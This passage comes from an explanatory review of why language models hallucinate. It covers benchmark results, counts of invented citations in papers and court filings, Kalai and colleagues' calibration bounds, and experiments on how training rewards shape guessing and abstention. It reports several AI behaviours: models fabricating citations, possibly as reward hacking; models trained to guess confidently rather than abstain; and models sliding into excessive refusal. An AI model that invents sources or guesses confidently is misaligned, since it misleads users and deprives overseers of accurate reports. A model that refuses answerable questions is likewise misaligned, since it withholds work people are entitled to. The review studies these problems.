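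| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | No | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 26% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5-thinking | No | Unsupported claims, and programming answers with an error | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience (original) | GPT-5 | No | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 81% |

The 81% is high in large part because of its denominator. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49% of all AA-Omniscience questions, and the comparable figure on SimpleQA is 26%. Much of the remaining difference is probably because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

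LongFact and HalluHard have different results but similar designs. Both require long answers and mostly count claims, and neither result involved web search. But LongFact's topics are well documented online, so the main facts appear many times in a model's training data. HalluHard's questions cover details of guidelines and little-cited papers, and each claim needs a source. A model can correctly state that a drug inhibits an enzyme and still be unable to cite the guideline page that says so.

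Fan and colleagues tested the effect of obscurity separately with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but little-known things, such as works by local artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that did not exist. Models were more likely to hallucinate about the real items and to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the traces an obscure item leaves in the training text, which are enough to make a guess seem worthwhile but too few to make it reliable. A test made entirely of invented names could therefore understate how often a model hallucinates.

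Answer length matters too. Models abstained far more often on these short questions than on the long-answer ones. A model asked for a paper's publication year can decline to answer, but when writing a three-paragraph explanation it tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with guesses and keep going.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucination. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. As reasoning effort increased, models wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make errors.

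Mistakes can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the areas that required citations. They fell in programming, apparently because those conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to a particular function or bug.

### Does a test without search still matter?

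Most popular chatbots can now search the web, which makes some older tests too easy. With search, GPT-4o Search Preview answers 90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so models have little room to improve. Fan and colleagues conclude that a useful test should stay difficult when models have tools. SimpleQA Verified removes many of the faulty questions but keeps the short, single-answer format that makes SimpleQA easy to solve by searching.

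Artificial Analysis, by contrast, still runs AA-Omniscience without tools. When it revised its general index of model ability in October 2026, it gave the test 15% of the total weight, with a third of that for avoiding hallucinations. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test, they argued that people can rely on a model only if it can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

That argument holds even for a model that can search, because it often has to decide whether a question needs a search. If it is confidently wrong about a date, it may never look the date up. It also has to interpret what it finds, and the HalluHard results show how often it does so incorrectly. A test with search better reflects what users will experience. A test without search is more useful for finding out whether a change in training, such as a new data order, has altered what a model has learned or when it guesses,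 because a good search engine can hide the difference.

### Invented citations in papers and courts

Tests measure how often models hallucinate on a chosen set of questions, which may not match what people ask in practice. Errors found in real use can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many answers they came from.

In a preprint posted in May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked for references to nonexistent works in papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network) and in PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. They built a system that tries to trace each cited title, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a summary on preLights, a site where biologists highlight preprints.

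A reference may be untraceable even if no language model invented it, because authors misspell titles and databases have gaps. Some references were untraceable long before chatbots existed, so the team used that earlier period as a baseline and estimated the excess with a regression. Suppose 1% of references were untraceable before language models and 1.5% are now. A million references would then include about 5,000 more untraceable ones than the old rate predicts. The real data showed an increase from mid-2024 onwards, and the estimate for 2025 was 146,932 invented citations across the four collections. The rough size of this estimate matters more than the exact number, which depends on the baseline staying the same. If researchers began citing more obscure kinds of source after 2024, language models would not be responsible for some of the excess.

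The method also misses references to real papers that do not support the claim, because it checks only whether the title exists. On HalluHard's research questions, models made this error more often than they cited nonexistent papers.

Courts have seen a similar rise. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had identified 1,598 court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully, and the tracker can include only cases in which somebody noticed the problem.

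Neither count measures how often a model invents a citation. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how many citations models produced in total, including those that authors and lawyers checked and deleted. They would also need to know which model produced each citation and whether it had access to search. Both counts could rise while models improve, because more people use them to write papers and briefs. The counts could also fall without models becoming more accurate, since journals and law firms can install software that checks references.

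## Why do models trained on true text state falsehoods?

Some hallucinations copy errors in the training text, but removing those errors would not eliminate hallucinations. A model learns to generate new text that resembles its training data, and it cannot always distinguish true new statements from false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved for a simplified setting that this leads to falsehoods even when every training statement is true. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof, first in the 2025 preprint and then in *Nature*, to models that are asked questions and can give answers such as "I don't know".

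### Telling valid statements from errors

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, with |V| and |E| denoting the number in each. They then define a yes-or-no task called "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier labels a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the examples come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. In their illustration, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error, but nothing in the wording shows which is which.

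Any language model can act as a classifier for this task, because it gives every statement x a probability, p̂(x). The classifier labels a statement valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it mislabels. Kalai and colleagues prove that

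err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

To see why the formula holds, suppose the classifier accepts an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examples, so accepting it adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the model must have given the error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least twice as much to err.

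Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. These rejections add only 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because training text supplies half of the examples. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

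For a single unknown birthday, the bound is almost exact. Ignoring leap years, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the examples, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

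If the model always gives the same wrong date instead, δ rises to 1 and the bound falls to zero, although the model is wrong every time. Poor calibration therefore removes the guarantee of errors without making the model more accurate.

Besides lacking information, a classifier can also fail because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", because it can use only the words "out of". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Counting letters is a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as tokens such as "EEP" and miscounts the Ds, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out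 and counts them correctly.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is useful mainly if δ is usually small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. This loss is low when the model gives that text high probability.

Suppose 50% of the training text falls above the threshold but only 40% of the model's output does. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number s slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ, the gap between the two shares, which here is 0.10. As long as δ is not zero, an adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training that finds such adjustments will push δ towards zero. The argument assumes the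 model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

Calibration does not require much knowledge. A weather forecaster who gives the city's average probability of rain every day is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Similarly, a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. These results support the general picture but don't measure δ directly. To estimate δ, a developer would have to sample statements from the training text and from the model, then compare how many in each sample exceed the threshold.

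### Facts that appear once

We need to know err_iiv before the formula can give a hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues work it out for what they call arbitrary facts, where knowing the right answer to one question does not help answer another. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's.

For such facts, the hallucination rate depends on the singleton rate, sr, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten training examples each give one person's birthday. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different little-known person's. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four birthdays appear only once.

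The singleton rate estimates how much the training text leaves out. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. An example picked at random from the ten has a two in ten chance of being about a person the other nine don't mention, so the next example has a roughly 20% chance of being about somebody new.

When a question concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the training data, a calibrated model gives a date about as often as the training text would, but has no information about which date is right. Kalai and colleagues' proof in the Nature supplement therefore treats the birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. On these questions the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so its overall error rate, err_iiv, is about half the missing share, and doubling it gives an error rate of about 20% for the model.

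The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%. If |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples, then

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance, because a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of what is missing. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, the bound depends heavily on N:

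| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on err | Error rate that a calibrated method can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | None (negative) | At most 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ | At most 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ | At most 0.20 |

The lower bound stays negative until there are about 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as meaning that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That figure is close to the formula's bound for a calibrated model and a very large training set, but it is too high for a million examples.

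The constants are the same in the preprint and in Nature. The supplement shows that the 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty, which gives 6 ln 300 (about 34.2), and then rounding up.

The last column of the table comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a method that performs almost as well as the lower bound allows. The method memorises every answer in the training data. For questions it has not seen, it guesses at random, exactly as often as the training text would give an answer. Kalai and Vempala had already used a less practical method to show that their earlier bound could not be much higher. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes two implications of that earlier work: calibrated models must hallucinate if enough is missing from the training data, and under stronger assumptions the hallucination rate roughly equals the share that is missing.

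This method remembers every fact it has seen even once, so it errs only on facts it has not seen. The number of singletons indicates how much is missing, but they are not necessarily the facts a model gets wrong.

The bound also assumes that each question is asked as often as it appears in the training text. In the example above, six questions in ten would be about Einstein. On a test made up of obscure questions, a model could hallucinate much more often than you would expect from the singleton rate.

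### What the singleton bound does not cover

The bound applies to facts without a pattern. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so it rarely gets them wrong even in sentences it has never seen. Country capitals have no such pattern, but models rarely get them wrong either. Each capital appears so many times in the training data that the singleton rate is zero, which makes the lower bound uninformative.

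A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. Authors, libraries and journals mention the same publication in many places, so few references should be singletons. Yet models often invent references, as the HalluHard results show. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is another case of a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their explanation is plausible, but their theorem does not establish it.

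As Kalai and colleagues state, their general analysis of errors also applies to models that search, because the formula with err_iiv holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. The singleton bound, however, assumes that the training examples are the model's only source of facts. It therefore sets no minimum error rate for a system that can look up a birthday when a user asks, though such a system can still misread what it finds.

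The singleton bound also leaves out several other causes of error. A model may copy a conspiracy theory from its training text. When a question is unlike most of that text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, the model may answer the more familiar version instead. Some tasks, such as decrypting a well-protected message, require too much computation. These problems generally add to the errors from missing facts.

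### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

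Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output looks nothing like ordinary text.

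Much of this disagreement is about whether the system must answer every question. If it must, it will sometimes be wrong, because nobody has recorded the answers to some questions. If it may abstain, it can avoid hallucination by leaving those questions unanswered, though a system that rarely answers is not very useful. Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models, and even for base models the minimum hallucination rate depends on how many facts the training text lacks.

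Abstention can greatly lower the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, answered only about 2% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. This shows that a developer can get a model to abstain often instead of always guessing, even though many tests still reward guesses. It doesn't test the theorem, because nobody outside Google knows how often the tested facts appeared in the model's training data.

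### Experiments with controlled facts

Outsiders can't count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so researchers have tested the theory on artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns built training sets in which they controlled the share of facts that appear only once. The journal PNAS published the paper in February 2026 after Kalai and Vempala reviewed it.

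Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each training example was a line of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But a bigram model can also produce a false line by joining parts of two true ones, so missing facts are not the only possible cause. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact formula because the size of each effect varied widely between models and datasets.

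Next they changed the calibration without changing the singleton rate. They took a trained bigram model and counted 312 of its 5,000 examples a second time, which made it overconfident about those facts. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. When they counted all 5,000 a second time, the effect disappeared, because doubling every count doesn't change the probabilities.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. In one run with T5-Small, about 28% of the biographies appeared once in the training data. After two-thirds of the training, they began showing the model a random 5% of the biographies ten times as often as the rest. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose.

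The abstract correctly describes this as keeping accuracy at its earlier level, but it omits a drawback. Without repetition, the model kept getting better at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", whereas with repetition it stopped improving. The repeated biographies also made up about a third of the text in the final stage. When the model then writes biographies freely, it is likely to reproduce the repeated ones more often, which lowers the share of false statements without teaching it anything about other people. Miao and Kearns warn about this kind of bias.

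The researchers also tried repeating the biographies at the start of fine-tuning instead of the end. This didn't change the T5 models' hallucination rate. The GPT-2 models hallucinated 8–10% less after early repetition, but more after late repetition. Repeating at both ends helped neither family. The paper recommends repetition in the final stage, which is poor advice for GPT-2 and perhaps for current chatbots, most of which share its basic design. Timing affected the rate in these experiments, but the direction depended on the kind of model.

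Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, studied hallucinations about facts in the training data. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, an album, "has track" and the track's name). Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data, and the data contained no false or conflicting statements. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, then gave each model a subject and a relation. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair.

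The models needed 20 or more passes over the training data to get close to their lowest hallucination rate. Even the largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts in that dataset. Always taking the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then listed fewer of the correct answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper.

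Every model had a hallucination rate of at least 50% on facts it had not seen, and very long training eventually raised this rate. For the same number of passes over the data, a larger dataset also raised the rate on facts the models had seen, because there was more to memorise.

In these results, real training falls short of the theorem's ideal method, which remembers a fact after seeing it once. Extra passes through the same data greatly reduced the models' errors on facts they had seen, without changing the singleton rate. A real model's hallucination rate therefore depends both on how well it has learned the facts in its training text and on what the text leaves out. The models were small, and the knowledge graph is an extreme case because ordinary text usually repeats a fact in different words.

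### Errors on facts that a model can recall

A model may fail to state a fact even when it has learned it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases in a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer.

For a question whose answer was St Basil's Cathedral, one model gave the first tokens of accepted answers a total probability of about 50%, split among "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 31%, so a program that always picks the most probable token began a wrong answer.

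Yeom and colleagues tested nine models post-trained to follow instructions. They counted a wrong answer as a "commitment failure" if the right answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 20%. These failures made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. They also rose in number, from 401 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 780 in the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model gave 900 fewer wrong answers.

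The headline figure probably overstates how often the models had learned the answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token and made its mistake after that. In one example, it wrote "Adam Levine" when the right answer was "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had learned the answer, because many names start that way.

The cases where the model chose a wrong first token are better evidence, but they made up between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers. Even in these cases, a total of 20% may only mean that the right answer was one of five reasonable guesses. The scoring also counted any answer that did not contain an accepted form as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

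A comparison with base models suggests that post-training contributes to confident errors. When instruction-tuned models chose a wrong first token, the average probability they assigned to it rose with model size, from 31% to 57% in the Qwen family and from 33% to 49% in the Llama family. In base models, that probability stayed at about 30% regardless of size.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, took a more direct approach by asking the models for the relevant facts separately. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may pick Einstein because he is strongly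 associated with relativity.

The models could easily compare the two scientists when the prompt supplied the facts. Given only the names, they were wrong on 2.5% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the prompt included a profile of each scientist, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no mistakes.

Two further questions checked whether each model knew the decisive fact about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 699 times, and in 61% of those cases it answered both factual questions correctly. Across the eight configurations, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. The models got both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. Lucky guesses on the factual questions are unlikely to explain shares this large, so many of the errors were probably failures to use knowledge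 the model had.

More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek's from 37% to 11%, which also suggests that the facts were often available but unused. It made little difference for GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others'.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which the odds of the tempting answer over the right one depend on how common each association is in the training text. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two answers. This comes close to assuming that the language model ignores the decisive clue, which is the behaviour they want to explain.

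In Hu and colleagues' data, the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. Every configuration had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest, so a simple preference for famous people cannot explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a strong link between a person and a particular prize, institution or field, but they could not check this because they had no access to the models' training data.

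The same paper found a similar problem with everyday choices. When a car wash is 50 metres away, many models advise walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These are probably reasoning errors rather than hallucinations about facts, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

### Can internal signals reveal the error?

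A model that could tell known names from unknown ones might abstain on the unknown ones. Models seem to make this distinction to some extent, since they abstained more often on works that Fan and colleagues had invented than on obscure real ones.

Familiarity with a name can't solve the problem in the scientist questions, because both names are familiar to the models. Hu and colleagues tested whether other signals could identify the wrong answers of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Some detectors used the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Others measured its uncertainty, for example by checking whether repeated answers agreed. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

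| Type of detector | Score on all scientist questions |
|---|---|
| Reads activations | 0.57–0.66 |
| Measures uncertainty | 0.53–0.58 |
| Compares the answer with both scientists' full profiles | 0.99 |

The activations did contain some information. When Hu and colleagues kept only the questions for which the model knew both facts, the best activation detector scored 0.73. That is still too low to rely on, and looking up the facts worked far better. Yeom and colleagues also report that hidden states contain signs of a commitment failure before the answer begins.

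Hron and colleagues found that the errors of larger models were harder to detect, even with a detector trained on the model's own answers. This may be partly because they measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.50 if half the answers are hallucinations, but only 0.05 if 5% are. Larger models hallucinated less, so their detectors would tend to score lower even if the detectors were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

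## Does training after pretraining reduce hallucination or add to it?

Post-training can reduce hallucination or add to it, depending largely on what it rewards. It can teach a model to abstain and to stop repeating popular falsehoods. But reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers teaches models to guess, and it may also reinforce false statements the model makes while reasoning.

A base model imitates its training text, including the errors. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. One of the methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This probably works because the training text usually contains the correct version of a popular falsehood too, so post-training only has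 to steer the model towards it. If someone's birthday is unpublished, the training text doesn't contain the correct answer, so the model has to learn to abstain.

Some of the largest measured reductions come from scoring abstentions above wrong answers in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning that scored a right answer at +1, an abstention at 0 and a wrong answer at −1. (This is not the Wei of the SimpleQA paper.) They tested Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets, with retrieved documents in the prompt. On average, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% of questions, and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

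Fine-tuning can instead raise the hallucination rate if it teaches facts that were not in the base model's training data, but that concerns when to teach facts.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is about which answer is right. The result also covers models that search the web, because a search can fail, and a wrong guess then still scores no lower than abstaining.

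They then looked at how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each response from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ten is a small sample, and several of these tests cover mathematics, programming or following instructions, where abstaining is less often useful than in factual recall. The survey dates from September 2025, and Artificial Analysis has since given some weight to avoiding hallucinations in its general index.

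On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also answered slightly more questions correctly (24% against 22%), according to Kalai and colleagues on OpenAI's website. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put o4-mini first, although a penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The comparison illustrates how accuracy rankings can reward guessing, but it isn't a controlled test because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess.

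### The same safeguard under two scoring rules

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai's team tested the effect of the scoring rule on four models from 2025, using all the SimpleQA questions. They added a simple consistency check that compares two sampled answers and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the check lowered accuracy, so it would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the rule, with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the models scored higher with the check at every penalty for wrong answers.

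A safeguard can lower a model's accuracy but raise its score on a test that penalizes wrong answers. Suppose it withholds 30 right answers and 200 wrong ones out of 1,000. Accuracy falls by three percentage points. If a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, the total score rises by 170. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the total rises by 1,770.

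Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold because, when it is hidden, the best-scoring model depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Larger penalties favor more cautious models, so developers can argue endlessly about which penalty is fair. If the prompt gives the threshold, a single model can in principle adjust to it and do best at every threshold. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE, already tell candidates how many marks they lose for a wrong answer.

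The experiment shows that accuracy can hide a real improvement. It does not show that companies discard such improvements. It also can't show what a model learns from a given reward, because a consistency check works without retraining.

### Changing only the reward

Experiments that train the same model with different rewards give more direct evidence. Many of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of responses to each question and a grader gives each response a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

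A right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If a group of responses to the same question contains only abstentions and wrong answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions get a negative advantage. Training with this reward can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it. TruthRL uses a three-level reward that scores abstention between a right and a wrong answer, which encourages abstention when the model's other responses are wrong and discourages it when they are right.

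Wei and colleagues trained the same models with each reward and compared the results with those from two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents. Each figure is a share of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

| Post-training added | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
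| Fine-tuning that includes "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention. It raised the share of right answers by about 5 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10. The three-level reward cut the share of wrong answers by more than half and lowered the share of right answers by only one point.

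The third row shows that it matters which questions a model abstains on, not only how often it abstains. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, fine-tuned the model to respond "I don't know". The resulting model abstained about as often as the one trained with the three-level reward, but it gave far fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so it was abstaining on the wrong questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three-level reward cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also reduced right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

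The choice of reward changed Llama's hallucination rate by 43 percentage points, although the models in every row had the same pretraining. Anyone comparing two pretraining orders by testing finished chatbots would therefore have to keep the post-training identical.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss of abstention in mathematics. They trained four small models on competition problems, then gave them problems that were unsolvable, for example because a necessary number was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unsolvable problems before training and 8% after. The other three models ended at 1% or less on that set, even though the prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know.

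Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those raised the refusal rate on the same set to between 79% and 85% for three of the models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition questions.

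The new habit carried over to factual questions: after this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable ones, such as "where are all aliens located?" But all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so this result doesn't show whether the model would still answer factual questions that have answers. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Some of the training may also have rewarded unnecessary refusals, since a manual check found that about 13% of the problems rewritten by the chosen model did not meet the standard for unanswerable problems.

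### Does benchmark scoring drive training?

These experiments support the incentive argument's claim about training, that a model rewarded only for right answers largely stops abstaining. Its other claim is that developers want high positions on accuracy leaderboards and therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues do not measure this pressure, and on OpenAI's website they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

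There is some evidence against a strong version of the claim, that leaderboards force developers to prefer guessing. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which abstains often. A defender can reply that an incentive only has to make guessing more common, and that the usual reward for training reasoning models marks answers right or wrong, as the benchmarks do. The point about the reward is convincing, but it suggests that new benchmark rules will reduce hallucinations only if developers change their training rewards to match.

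*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument, contending that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, must always generate some continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one. On this view, rewards can change the style of the output but not the need to produce it. The premise is fair, but "I don't know" is also a continuation, and the TruthRL results show that a reward can make that answer much more common. The objection is stronger as a point about knowledge, because rewarding abstention does not give a model the facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues would agree on this point, since they trace the original errors to pretraining.

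Invented citations are a harder case for the incentive argument. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared base models with post-trained versions from the same families on 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, such as by providing references that look right but don't exist.

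Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the base models. Across 12 checkpoints, the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis.

However, Naboulsi's results did not support the registered prediction that bears most directly on incentives, which was that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. Some questions concerned real but obscure works and others had no correct citation, but the predicted pattern did not appear with either 12 or 15 checkpoints. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the overall rise, because post-training teaches models to do what the user asks, and a base model that ignores a request for references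 can't invent any. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. The TruthRL experiments did that for short answers, but not for citations.

### Rewards that give credit for abstaining

A fixed reward for abstention can lead a model to abstain too much early in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that the groups that influence abstention at that stage mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then always has a positive advantage, and the model can fall into an "abstention trap" before it has found the right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that moderate abstention rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The results are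 compatible if larger models find right answers more often at the start, which would keep them out of the trap.

A fixed reward also sets one level of caution for every user, although someone checking a drug dose needs more certainty than someone doing a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for benchmarks. A target of 0.9 means that at least 90% of the model's answers, excluding abstentions, should be right.

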